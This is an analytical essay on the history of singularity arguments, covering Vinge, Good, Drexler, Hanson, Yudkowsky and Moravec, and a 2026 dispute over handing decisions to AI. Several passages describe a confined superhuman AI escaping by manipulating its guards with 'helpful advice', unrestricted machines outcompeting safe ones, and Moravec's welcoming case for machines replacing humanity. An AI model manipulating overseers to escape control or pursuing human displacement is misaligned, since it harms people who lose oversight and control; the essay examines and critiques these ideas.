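Vinge quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and the condition that it be docile. He thought Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

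The comparison with rabbits is a good one for ability, but less so for motives. People have no reason to obey rabbits, because rabbits didn't make them and natural selection gave them no wish to serve rabbits. Engineers will make the machine and may be able to influence what it wants. Greater intelligence alone doesn't show that it would refuse to help, since brilliant doctors treat patients who are less intelligent than they are. Vinge allowed for something like this when he wrote that people have the freedom to "establish initial conditions". He compared them to someone who sets off an avalanche with a small push, and added that it may not be clear which push is the right one.

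Vinge therefore needed separate arguments that people could not keep the machine obedient by force or by design, and he gave one against each.

### Locked in a house

K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced many readers to nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman machines would soon be possible and would be a threat. But he thought people could use them safely. According to Vinge, Drexler believed people could confine a machine with rules or physical barriers, examine its results, and use only those. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution". The weakest part of Good's plan was that the machine had to be docile, and strong enough confinement would remove that requirement.

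Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years, he had little doubt, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to bring about an escape. At that ratio the prisoner has a great deal of time:

| Time for the masters | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
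| 1 second | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,000 years |

A guard who takes ten seconds to read a message gives the prisoner almost four months to think about the next one. If a committee meets overnight to discuss whether a piece of advice is safe, the prisoner has over a thousand years to consider the committee's likely objections.

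The prisoner would have much less opportunity to learn, however. If the guards answer a hundred questions a day, an answer arrives about once every 27 years of the prisoner's time. The prisoner can learn by trial and error what persuades the guards only as fast as they react. Drexler's side could also narrow the connection. A machine limited to a hundred yes-or-no answers a day sends 100 bits, enough for about a dozen letters of text. That leaves very little room for manipulation, but a cure for a disease would also take a long time to arrive. To get more from the machine, the guards have to let more through, and a rival who checks less will benefit sooner.

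Vinge's example also assumes that the confined mind wants to escape, because any human reader would. Thinking fast doesn't produce that wish, although a machine with a difficult task might want to leave because there are more computers outside. His argument makes a strong case that confinement is a poor defence against a fast mind that wants to leave, at least if people act on its advice, but it doesn't prove that every confined machine would get out.

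The prisoner in the house has only what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", an ordinary human mind running very fast. He thought such a mind would probably burn out after a few weeks of outside time. To show how "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind, would differ, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He didn't work out how a strongly superhuman mind would escape, and given his view of such minds, he could hardly have done so.

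### Rules strict enough to be safe

The other way to restrain the machine is to build rules into its mind, like the laws that forbid Isaac Asimov's fictional robots to harm people. Vinge argued that loose rules would leave the machine dangerous, while rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than machines without them. Competition would then favour the more dangerous machines.

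Even a small handicap can matter when machines design their successors. Suppose an unrestricted machine doubles its ability with each generation, while a restricted one multiplies its ability by only 1.8. After ten generations, the restricted machine has about 35 percent of the unrestricted one's ability. A careful laboratory whose restricted machine started out three times as capable would lose its lead in the eleventh generation.

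Both steps of the dilemma are open to doubt. Rules do reduce a machine's ability when they forbid something it would otherwise do, but a rule against harming people would not limit a machine that had no wish to harm them. Vinge considered restraints on a mind and said little about what the mind might want. Competition favours the unrestricted machine only if its owner can benefit from it. A company may well prefer a slower machine that manages its money reliably to a faster one that steals from it. The danger is greatest when the harm falls on others, or comes so late that the owner has already won the market.

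Vinge still found the idea of a rule-bound servant attractive. He imagined a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. People would live among "benevolent gods" in a universe they didn't understand. He remarked that he might wish to become one of the gods himself.

### Worse than extinction

Vinge thought that if people could neither prevent the Singularity nor confine it, the result could be "pretty bad". Humanity might die out. He repeated Drexler's remark that governments equipped with nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. But he thought extinction might not be the most frightening possibility.

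His alternative starts from the ways people treat animals. A superhuman mind might contain many lesser minds, and a posthuman world would still have uses for minds about as capable as a human one. Some would only process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication to their work that "would put them in a mental hospital" today. These might be the nearest thing to human beings left. Such a world would have plenty of minds of human ability and no extinction in the full sense, but it could still be a place of servitude on an enormous scale.

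Vinge recalled that Good had once proposed a remedy, the Meta-Golden Rule, which Vinge paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He could not find where Good had said it and asked readers for help in the essay's notes. The 2013 reprint still gives no source. Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends didn't believe in it because it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

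The ordinary Golden Rule has an obvious benefit, since a neighbour can return a kindness or an injury. An inferior such as a chicken can't, so the Meta-Golden Rule benefits a mind only if some superior notices how it treats its inferiors and treats it accordingly. Let *c* be what a mind gives up by being kind to its inferiors, *b* what it gains from being treated kindly by a superior, and *p* the probability that such a superior exists and acts in this way. The mind then gains from kindness only if *pb* is greater than *c*. The most powerful mind has no superior, so for it *p* is actually zero, though it might never be certain that it was the most powerful.

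*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) listed a bargain of this kind among the reasons superintelligences might leave room for people. Each would give a quintillionth of its capacity to the species that created it. It would do so because about one species in a quintillion could check how earlier superintelligences had behaved before creating its own, and presumably would not go ahead if they had behaved badly. The share is so small because so few species could check. Yudkowsky gave the idea a low probability.

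Vinge thought that if people managed to follow the rule themselves, this might be evidence of how plausible such kindness is in the universe. The present evidence is mixed at best, since people keep pets but also run factory farms.

### Amplifying people instead

Most people who imagined superhuman intelligence imagined a computer. Vinge drew attention to another path, using machines and networks to make people more intelligent, which he called intelligence amplification, or IA. He believed this was already happening, largely unnoticed, and claimed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time.

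He expected IA to be much easier than building a separate mind, because the hardest problems of development have already been solved in human beings, and engineers could build on a working mind without first finding out how it works. He also mentioned possible precedents in biology: A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and Lynn Margulis's view that cooperation between organisms is a great driving force in evolution.

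Many of his proposed projects were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, hoping this would do for IA what computer entrants had done for AI. By 2003 he reported that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, had developed matches between computer-assisted players. He also suggested decision-support programs that people would guide as well as consult, and software that would make a group more effective than its individual members. Of all his projects, he thought the internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

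Direct connections to the brain were more ambitious. Vinge thought even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose words from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. At 8 bits a character, a 2,000-character page would take 160 seconds at the first rate and less than a fiftieth of a second at the second. The faster connection would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding such a channel to the brain's existing senses would be harder still, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the hardware.

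IA seems to answer the comparison with rabbits, since people would themselves become the superior minds. Vinge had hoped to find it clearly safer than AI, but he didn't. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly, and an amplified person would too. A mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one based on "fang and talon". Even a version that included everybody, in which the internet woke up along with all mankind, could look like a nightmare. Vinge was sure only that the IA projects deserved consideration and might give people more options.

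His doubt is reasonable, but the two paths have different weaknesses. An amplified person already has affections and a conscience, which nobody has to program, and other people have long experience of judging human character. But that person may also be vain or vengeful, and already has a place in politics from which to act on those faults. A new machine would not necessarily have these faults or the affections. Nobody could pursue IA without also advancing AI, because, as Vinge noted, advances in one often help the other.

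### The best people could ask for

Vinge then imagined that people could shape the Singularity as they liked. He thought they should ask for humans to become their own successors, so that knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Progress would never end, and people could live as long as the universe could be made to last.

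Even this world worried Vinge. He argued that a mind that never grows can't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would be more like a tape loop than a person. But if a mind grows large enough, he asked, what fellow-feeling can it have with the person it once was? Someone who wants to live for a million years may be hoping for the survival of a being who will remember her the way adults remember infancy.

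Vinge thought there was a deeper problem than long life. Minds in the new era would exchange far more information than speech or writing can carry. They might copy parts of themselves, merge, and expand or shrink to fit a problem. This resembled people's happiest dreams, in which they could truly know one another, but it was also a lot like his own worst case. He concluded that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds that can exchange only a little information.

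Some moral ideas do depend on minds being separate. If a woman makes a copy of herself for an afternoon, the copy steals a car, and the two then merge, it's hard to say whom the court should punish, or whether the copy's promises bind her. But suffering is still bad for a mind that has a fast connection to its neighbours. Vinge's fear of enslaved minds assumes that their condition would be bad, which would be hard to explain if good and evil no longer applied. He didn't think ethics would disappear. He saw glimmerings of a new one in the Meta-Golden Rule and in telling self from other by the bandwidth between them, and he thought that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost.

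Vinge's conclusion is neither optimistic nor pessimistic about the Singularity's value. He didn't predict whether the outcome would be good or bad, and he doubted that people's present standards could fully judge it.

### The debate of 1998

Vinge told *Wired* in 1995 that everything beyond the Singularity was completely unknowable. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* to get such claims examined properly. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Drexler and Moravec. Those three did not comment, but thirteen others did, and Vinge answered each of them. An open discussion followed on the Extropian list from 6 to 20 September.

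Vinge was surprised that the most frequent criticism, made by several commentators, was of the idea that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He was used to hearing that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one, but most of the commentators accepted that it could be done. Hanson argued that a creature with a human level of understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. A goldfish doesn't understand people because, unlike them, it can't think abstractly at all. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it better, since they couldn't tell what difference their actions would make.

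Vinge still had an intuition in favour of the strong claim but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. He was prepared to defend a milder claim, that progress after the Singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past. He even suggested that there could be a superhuman being that people might largely understand. Only a small part of what goes on in a human mind is conscious, and the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's. The being would have extraordinarily good intuition, produced by a vast amount of unconscious processing.

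Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking about the subject, and asked Vinge to rebuke his admirers who scolded others for trying. Vinge replied that speculating about superhuman minds was fun, and would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly.

The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superhuman machines would dominate people. He argued that people don't dominate bacteria, which live almost everywhere and arguably rule the Earth. Vinge agreed that people and superhuman minds might coexist, perhaps because the machines would prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. But he added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck on Earth. Nielsen's comparison also offers limited comfort, because people kill bacteria by the billion when it suits them, even though bacteria as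 a group do well.

### More's doubt and Yudkowsky's reply

The other large question was how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Max More was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to something "drastically superintelligent". He argued that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to make themselves much smarter. Even a very fast machine would have to wait for experimental results and work with slower people and institutions. He predicted a surge instead of a Singularity, with great improvements taking years, decades or even centuries.

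Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He analysed it with three quantities. Power is the computing capacity available to an AI. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence, in turn, helps the AI rewrite its own code and so become more efficient. Over a short period power stays roughly fixed, so everything depends on the loop between the other two. If *I* is intelligence and *E* efficiency, each gain in intelligence leads to another gain *r* times as large, where

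*r* = (extra *I* per unit of *E*) × (extra *E* per unit of *I*).

The AI is at a bottleneck when *r* is small, and has reached what Yudkowsky called a Transcend Point when each gain leads to another at least as large.

Take a machine with an intelligence of 100 on some scale, whose first improvement to itself adds 10:

| Rounds of improvement | Each gain half the last | Each gain equal to the last | Each gain 10 percent larger |
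|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 119 | 150 | 161 |
| 10 | just under 120 | 200 | 259 |
| 50 | just under 120 | 600 | about 11,700 |

As in Good's intelligence explosion, self-improvement levels off if each gain is half the last and accelerates if each gain is larger than the last, but the ratio between successive gains, *r*, wouldn't stay constant in practice. Yudkowsky expected *r* to be low at first, while the AI could only refine its existing code, and to jump once it understood its own design well enough to invent new abilities. He cited EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program, which could revise its own problem-solving rules but could not program itself for new domains. His best guess was that the AI would be stuck below human level for a long time, then quickly surpass it.

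He also argued that an AI with every human ability would already be more than human, because it would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. A Kasparov with these advantages could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have a million moves checked in a fraction of a second. Such an AI might also perceive program code as directly as people see shapes, which would make it a far better programmer than the people who built it.

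Yudkowsky treated More's side fairly, observing that all human beings operate at much the same level of intelligence and that this might be a universal bottleneck where AIs would stop too. He answered that an unthinking biological process wires human brains, so the human record doesn't show what happens when a mind of human intelligence redesigns itself. This is a good reply to More's point about human scientists, who can't edit their neurons. But it depends on an AI understanding its own code well enough to make large improvements, and an AI that can read its code doesn't necessarily understand it.

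Computing power could also decide whether an AI stalled at human level. If a crude AI needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain to reach human level, then once it became as efficient as a brain, it could do the same thinking with 1 percent of its hardware and use the rest to exceed that level. If it needed only a tenth of a brain's power and had no more available, it might stay at human level for years. Yudkowsky thought such a delay could last ten years at most. He twice conceded that More could be right, and called his own claim that there would be no later bottleneck "just a guess".

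His analysis shows what would have to be true for an intelligence explosion, but neither he nor More had measurements of *r*. Hanson argued that *r* would probably fall because engineers make the easiest improvements first, so each later one is harder to find. The length of each round also matters. If a round of growing gains takes an hour, fifty rounds take about two days. If each needs a year of experiments, the machine in the last column takes ten years to reach 259, much closer to More's surge. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) distinguished the familiar slow mode of economic growth, limited by people's impatience to consume, from a fast mode limited only by the world's wealth. He estimated from historical trends that the economy might enter the fast mode in about another century and a half.

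### Hoping to be wrong about the speed

In his 2003 notes in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge distinguishes a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman minds would take control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which would last decades, perhaps more than a century. He thought people could plan and experiment during a soft takeoff but could do very little about a hard one.

In 1998 Vinge expected the transition to be extremely fast, but he wrote that a slow one would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for it. If More was right, people would have time to notice a badly behaved machine and correct it. Vinge's worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race, which he thought might be "a real extinction event". In this scenario, two countries each believe that the first to achieve superhuman intelligence will win permanently. They spy on each other with ever better technology,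 until the race comes down to a few last hours in which both take enormous risks.

Yudkowsky's contribution to the debate presented the Singularity as both good and practically inevitable. Vinge responded, "Yes, yes! I want to say," but he distrusted his own enthusiasm. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and bound to happen, and the combination persuades people whether or not either claim is true.

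## Hans Moravec's case for machines as humanity's heirs

By 1998 Moravec had been saying for twenty years that intelligent machines were both good and bound to happen. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that their development was "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, and that they could soon displace people from existence. This didn't greatly alarm him, because he regarded the machines as humanity's "mind children". He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". In Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile of him, Vinge said Moravec "puts the rest of the technological optimists to shame", and added that he meant it as praise.

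Moravec's *Robot* (1998) updated *Mind Children* (1988). Both books developed a case he had made in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978).

### How much computing a brain is worth

Moravec spent most of the 1970s getting a robot to cross a room. By 1979 it succeeded three times out of four, but took five hours to travel 90 feet. His adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers lacked only the right programs, but Moravec concluded that they were about a million times too slow.

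To measure the gap, he needed a piece of nervous tissue that did a job engineers already knew how to program. He chose the retina, which detects edges and movement before it sends anything to the rest of the brain. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, he counted a million output fibres, each reporting about ten results a second. A vision program needed at least 100 instructions to compute one such result. The retina therefore does the work of

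1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

which was about the speed of the fastest supercomputer then on sale.

The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. Moravec compromised on a factor of 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. In *Robot* he used volume alone, which raised his estimate to 100 trillion, as he explained in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. He argued that growing two small neurons takes about as many resources as growing one twice the size, so evolution should maximize the computation in each cubic millimetre, regardless of the number of cells.

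He got his dates from the price of computing, which had fallen by a factor of 1,000 every twenty years since the beginning of the century. A desk computer of the late 1980s was about a million times too weak, so it needed two such periods, or forty years. Moravec recorded how his forecasts changed in the preface to *Robot* (1998) and in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004):

| Forecast | Instructions per second needed | Machine | Expected wait |
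|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 1 trillion | Millions of linked microprocessors, for billions of dollars | As little as 10 years |
| Updates of the 1978 essay | About 1 trillion | A multimillion-dollar computer | 20 years |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 personal computer | 40 years |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | 40 years |

Moravec's predicted wait for a computer to match the human brain was no shorter in 1998 than in 1988, although the later prediction was for a cheaper computer with ten times as much computing power. He admitted that his schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

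In Hanson (1998), *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the transhumanist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain, because it is a flat and highly specialised tissue while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Working from the connections between small groups of neurons, he got a figure 100 times larger than Moravec's. If computing power doubles every year, as Moravec believed it was doing in the late 1990s, a hundredfold error delays Moravec's predicted date by only seven years or less.

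Hanson questioned whether hardware was the obstacle. Chess programs and speech recognition had improved as computers got faster, but many researchers had avoided those fields because the work needed so much computing. They thought their own programs mainly lacked knowledge. Moravec replied with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations achieve human-level AI in year 20. If their employer fires half of them and spends the money on better computers for the rest, the hardware is ready in year 19. With only ten researchers, each with a supercomputer, it is ready in year 14, but Moravec thought ten people couldn't do enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the model didn't specify how many trials the job would take. Without that number, Moravec's curve gives a date for affordable hardware but not for knowing how to use it.

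Moravec's hardware forecast has been largely accurate. Graphics cards that cost about a thousand dollars can now do more than 100 trillion simple operations a second, though these are not the general-purpose instructions he counted. Robots have developed more slowly than he predicted. He expected them to have a lizard's abilities by 2010 and a mouse's by 2020, with humanlike reasoning only after 2030. As of December 2026, reasoning has come sooner than he expected, but robots that can do ordinary housework unaided are still rare.

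### Why machines should inherit

Moravec's case for succession begins with competition. Machines as clever as people would be cheaper to make and maintain, and they could work in places where keeping people alive is very expensive. A human colony in space needs air and artificial gravity, but engineers could design a machine "to live in free space and love it". Moravec thought communities with more machines would therefore expand faster, and the ratio of people to machines would approach zero no matter how benevolent the machines were.

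Suppose a settlement starts with a million people for every machine. The people double in number every 30 years and the machines every two. After about 43 years there are as many machines as people, and after about 85 years there are a million machines for every person. By then the number of people has also grown about sevenfold. This kind of competition makes people a tiny minority without killing anyone. For people to die out, the machines must also take something people need. Moravec expected this in space at least. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he wrote that an entity that fell behind its neighbours there was "likely to be eaten", its matter and energy reorganised for another's purposes.

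Moravec's next premise was that only a growing culture can survive indefinitely. If a culture that stands still has a 1 percent chance each century of meeting a fatal virus or asteroid, its chance of lasting 100,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If a growing culture starts with the same risk but halves it every century, its total risk over all future time is about 2 percent. On these figures, it would be worth building the machines even if they had a 50 percent chance of destroying the culture at the start.

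But people alive today would see it differently, because the machines would raise their risk of catastrophe over the next century from 1 percent to 50 percent for the sake of a culture that might last 100,000 years. The premise also supports growth in general, and a human civilisation with good telescopes and vaccines might grow enough to deal with asteroids and viruses.

Moravec therefore needed a claim about what is worth preserving. In a passage of *Mind Children* reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he complained that genes usually survive a person's death but much of what the person learned does not. Machines could preserve what people learned and build on it. In 1978 he argued that biology has condemned everyone to death anyway, so people can hope to live on only in their children and culture. He thought they should be glad to see that culture become as capable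 as possible. He expected "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes" to inherit the universe. He thought machines would probably preserve the information in human minds and genes as well, and could use it to recreate a human community if there was ever a reason to.

### Moving a mind out of its brain

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec called it an "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake people in every area. He argued that genetic engineering wouldn't help enough, because improved people would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures, and would still think with slow neurons. In *After Life*, he called such a superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot". In 1978, he wrote that there was a way for "the egomaniacs among us", himself included, to join the machines.

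Moravec proposed transferring the mind to a computer, which people now call uploading. In his thought experiment, a patient lies conscious in an operating room beside a computer with no program. A robot surgeon opens her skull and places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on her brain. The surgeon scans the top layer, writes a program that models the tissue, and adjusts the program until its signals match those of the living cells.

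The surgeon then gives the patient a button. While she holds it down, the program's signals replace those of the top layer. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the change permanent, removes the cells and goes on to the next layer. Eventually her skull is empty and her old body dies. She opens her eyes in a new body and can speed up her thinking a thousandfold.

The procedure is gradual, so there is no obvious moment at which the patient dies. But small changes can add up to a large one, just as removing grains from a heap of sand eventually destroys it even though no single removal seems to.

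The button test can also show that the program does the same work as the tissue, but it doesn't settle whether that is enough for a mind. The patient uses the intact parts of her brain to report her experience, and those parts receive the same signals whether or not she is holding the button down. She would therefore report no difference even if the simulated part had no experience at all.

Copying causes a more serious problem. Moravec pointed out that a surgeon could load the finished program into two machines. Each would remember the patient's childhood and claim to be her. They can't both be the patient, because then they would be the same person as each other, even though one might be on the moon while the other was at home. If neither is the patient, having her memories and personality isn't enough to make someone her.

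Moravec could reply that survival doesn't require identity. If what matters is that someone carries on the patient's memories and projects, two such people are better than one. He accepted that uploaded minds would exchange memories until the idea of a separate person lost its present meaning. An uploaded woman who replaced 1 percent of her memories with other people's each year would have less than 1 percent of her original memories left after 500 years. Filiss, in *Uploading*, quotes Moravec as conceding in 1993 that a mind altered far enough would no longer be human in any sense. Uploading therefore lets people take part in the succession, but it doesn't let them keep their human minds permanently.

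Copying human minds into machines might also come too late. Moravec estimated that efficient programs could do the work of a brain at 100 trillion instructions per second. That allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably not enough to simulate a real one. If a faithful copy of a particular person needed 1,000 times as much computing, and computing power doubled every year, machines would match human ability about ten years before anyone could join them.

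### Pensions from the robots

For people who stayed as they were, the preview of *Robot* promises "a comfortable retirement before we fade away". Moravec had described in *The Age of Robots* how this might work. As robots replaced workers, industry would make more and more goods for people who no longer earned the money to buy them. Governments would therefore tax the automated companies to fund pensions, and would gradually lower the retirement age until people retired at birth. He also mentioned a proposal by the engineer James Albus to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries.

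The scheme depends on people keeping political power. Robots would not be able to vote, and Moravec saw little reason for qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could build them to enjoy it. This fits badly with calling the machines humanity's children, since few people would admire parents who bred a child to enjoy servitude.

Engineers would also build laws into the companies' software. A powerful reasoning system would work out plans, and much simpler modules would judge how desirable their results were. These modules would contain the law, perhaps including all of corporate law, with weights to settle conflicts. Such a company would have no wish to cheat, though Moravec expected it to find "creative interpretations" that people would have to correct. Other companies would suppress any company that went wrong, and antitrust rules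 would break up any that grew too large.

Moravec's plan partly avoids Vinge's objection that safe machines would lose to unrestricted ones, because lawful companies would act together against outlaws and each company would have to please human customers to make money. But Moravec expected countries to dissolve into small communities, which he called tribes. Tribes would set their own taxes, and companies would leave any tribe that taxed too heavily. To sell their products, companies would also study human psychology closely enough to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". They could probably steer voters, who are supposed to be in control, in the same way.

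Moravec agreed when Platt told him that the system seemed unstable. He said everything would depend on how people created it, and that drafting these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. The system might fail, he said, if a company with a research division in space went bankrupt on Earth. The division would no longer have an owner, a customer or a tax bill, and it would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Such machines would compete for the solar system's matter and energy. In an interview excerpt published by Elon University, Moravec says he doesn't think humanity will last long under those conditions.

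Moravec never said exactly how long humanity's retirement would last. In the preview, he expected "tame" machines to support people only "for a while", and wrote that the future belonged to the "wild" ones. *The Age of Robots* puts the comfortable life around 2050 and the free development of machines in space at 2100 and beyond. This suggests at least two generations of comfort before machines from space might become a threat, and perhaps more, since he hoped the companies' police rules could also defend the Earth.

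### How unconditional was he?

Moravec's optimism about the short term depended on people writing good laws, building them into the machines and continuing to vote for their pensions. If they failed, humanity's retirement would be short or never begin.

His approval of what came afterwards didn't depend on any of this. If the laws failed early, people would disappear sooner, but their machines would still inherit human culture and keep improving it. He was close to an unconditional optimist, since he expected competition to produce these heirs whatever any one country or laboratory decided.

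Moravec's approval of machine heirs depended on what they would be like, and for that he relied on predictions. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expected machines to "share our goals and values" because they would learn from people. In 1993 he gave reasons why they might remain decent in space, out of reach of human law. He thought they would keep tested principles in a rarely changed "constitution", because they couldn't foresee the effects of changing it. They would also be able to remember billions of acquaintances, so a cheat would find it hard to make new deals.

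A good reputation is valuable when others have something to offer. A superintelligence that broke a promise to another would lose a useful partner for millions of years. It would lose very little by breaking one to people, unless other superintelligences took this as a sign of how it would treat them. Moravec also wrote that natural selection would remain the final arbiter and that the constitutions would evolve. Selection would then preserve kindness only as long as kind machines did at least as well as the others. Competition, which was supposed to make succession unavoidable, could therefore remove the values that were the reason to welcome it.

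### Are they really our children?

Moravec told Platt that the robots would be "a continuation of us". In another excerpt published by Elon University, he says they would no more mean humanity's extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents'. Parents generally accept that their children will have different values and outlive them, and don't think this makes having children a mistake.

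Children can reject their parents' religion and politics and still resemble them in much deeper ways, such as feeling pain and growing attached to people, without anyone designing them to. A machine has such traits only if its builders include them or its training happens to produce them. Moravec could answer that a robot raised among people would learn to model their feelings. He described one that would get an internal trouble signal whenever it detected distress, and so learn to act kindly. That might work, but engineers would have to include the signal and later machines would have to keep it.

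Parents also don't die because their children grow up. If a man dies at 80 and leaves his house to his daughter, she hasn't taken anything he could have kept. If she evicts him when he is 40 because she can make better use of the house, few people would call it an inheritance, even though she is his daughter. Succession resembles the inheritance if people live out their lives and choose to have no more children, but it resembles the eviction if machines take the resources people need, as Moravec thought the wild ones might.

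His argument from competition doesn't remove this difficulty. Something people can't prevent may still be bad, like a fatal disease with no cure. If people can't prevent succession, it is sensible to prepare for it and try to have good heirs, as Moravec might say, but that gives nobody a reason to welcome it. He also ended *Mind Children* by saying that people can now choose their own goals and guide their own evolution. If so, they could choose to slow the machines down, and he needs to show why they shouldn't.

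Moravec would let voters decide on pensions, taxes and the rules for leaving Earth, but he didn't suggest asking them whether they wanted successors at all. Most people alive have never agreed to be replaced. His defenders can point out that nobody asked the world's permission before inventing printing or the steam engine, and that no generation can consent to everything that follows. But people could adapt to those inventions, whereas Moravec's machines are meant to replace them entirely.

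### An heir without experiences

The comparison with children is hardest to assess when the heir is intelligent but unconscious. A baker who has spent her life improving her recipes could, for example, leave them to her son, who would bake from them and eat the bread with his friends, or to an automated bakery that would go on improving them after everyone had died. The bakery might preserve the recipes better than her son would, although there would be nobody to taste the bread it made.

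Human children always have both culture and conscious experience, so comparing machines to them can't show which of the two makes succession worth welcoming. An unconscious machine would have the culture without the experience. Moravec's argument about culture seems to support the automated bakery as much as the son, while Good gave a world without consciousness a value of zero.

Moravec would probably have denied that an unconscious heir was possible. In *Mind Children* he wrote that he saw the beginnings of awareness in machines' internal models of the world, and believed it would develop into consciousness comparable to that of humans. He told Platt that a robot's internal processes, translated into human terms, would read like a description of consciousness. He asked how anyone could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it said it was and seemed to be. But it may be just as impossible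 to prove that a robot is conscious, and a decision to let such machines replace humanity would depend on whether they are.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Succession still has prominent defenders. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital or augmented minds was inevitable. He argued that no authority speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He said people could choose whether to be proud of these beings as their offspring or horrified by them.

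In November 2026, AI leaders argued about a more limited step, letting superintelligent AI make decisions for people. Mills (2026) described the dispute for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Some people at the AI company Anthropic reportedly believed that sufficiently advanced systems could eventually take over some decision-making. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of human "agency and control". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human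 control over to AI*. His reply treated whether machines should govern people as a separate question from whether they should do more of people's work. Moravec's plan for the retirement years similarly had robots running the companies and people keeping the vote, but he didn't expect that to last.

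## The argument that a superintelligence would find the right goals

Moravec expected machines to remain decent because they would learn from people and need good reputations among themselves. Yudkowsky had a simpler reason for hope. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what is right and do it, and he first argued this when he was about seventeen. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced a web page called *Staring into the Singularity*, in which he tried to convince readers that people would find smarter beings utterly incomprehensible. The page also gave an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

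To justify hoping that beings nobody could understand would do good, Yudkowsky needed an argument that applied to any highly intelligent mind. He tried to work one out over the next three years.

### From a tissue to the meaning of life

In December 1996 Yudkowsky defended his claim that "the Powers will be ethical" against Damien Sullivan, another member of the Extropian list. "Powers" is the word for superintelligences in Vinge's fiction. Sullivan had asked why life should have the same meaning for everybody, and said that to him the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him.

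Yudkowsky replied with a theory of goals. In his example, a man crosses a room to get a tissue. He wants the tissue to blow his nose, and he wants to blow his nose to stop an itch, which is unpleasant because evolution made it so. If a tissue is already within reach, crossing the room is pointless, so it's useful for a mind to ask why it has each of its goals. Yudkowsky thought most such chains of reasons end in something that evolution or upbringing put there without justification. A mind that questioned everything would look for a goal that justified itself. He called such a goal the Meaning of Life and compared it with a First Cause, which needs no earlier cause.

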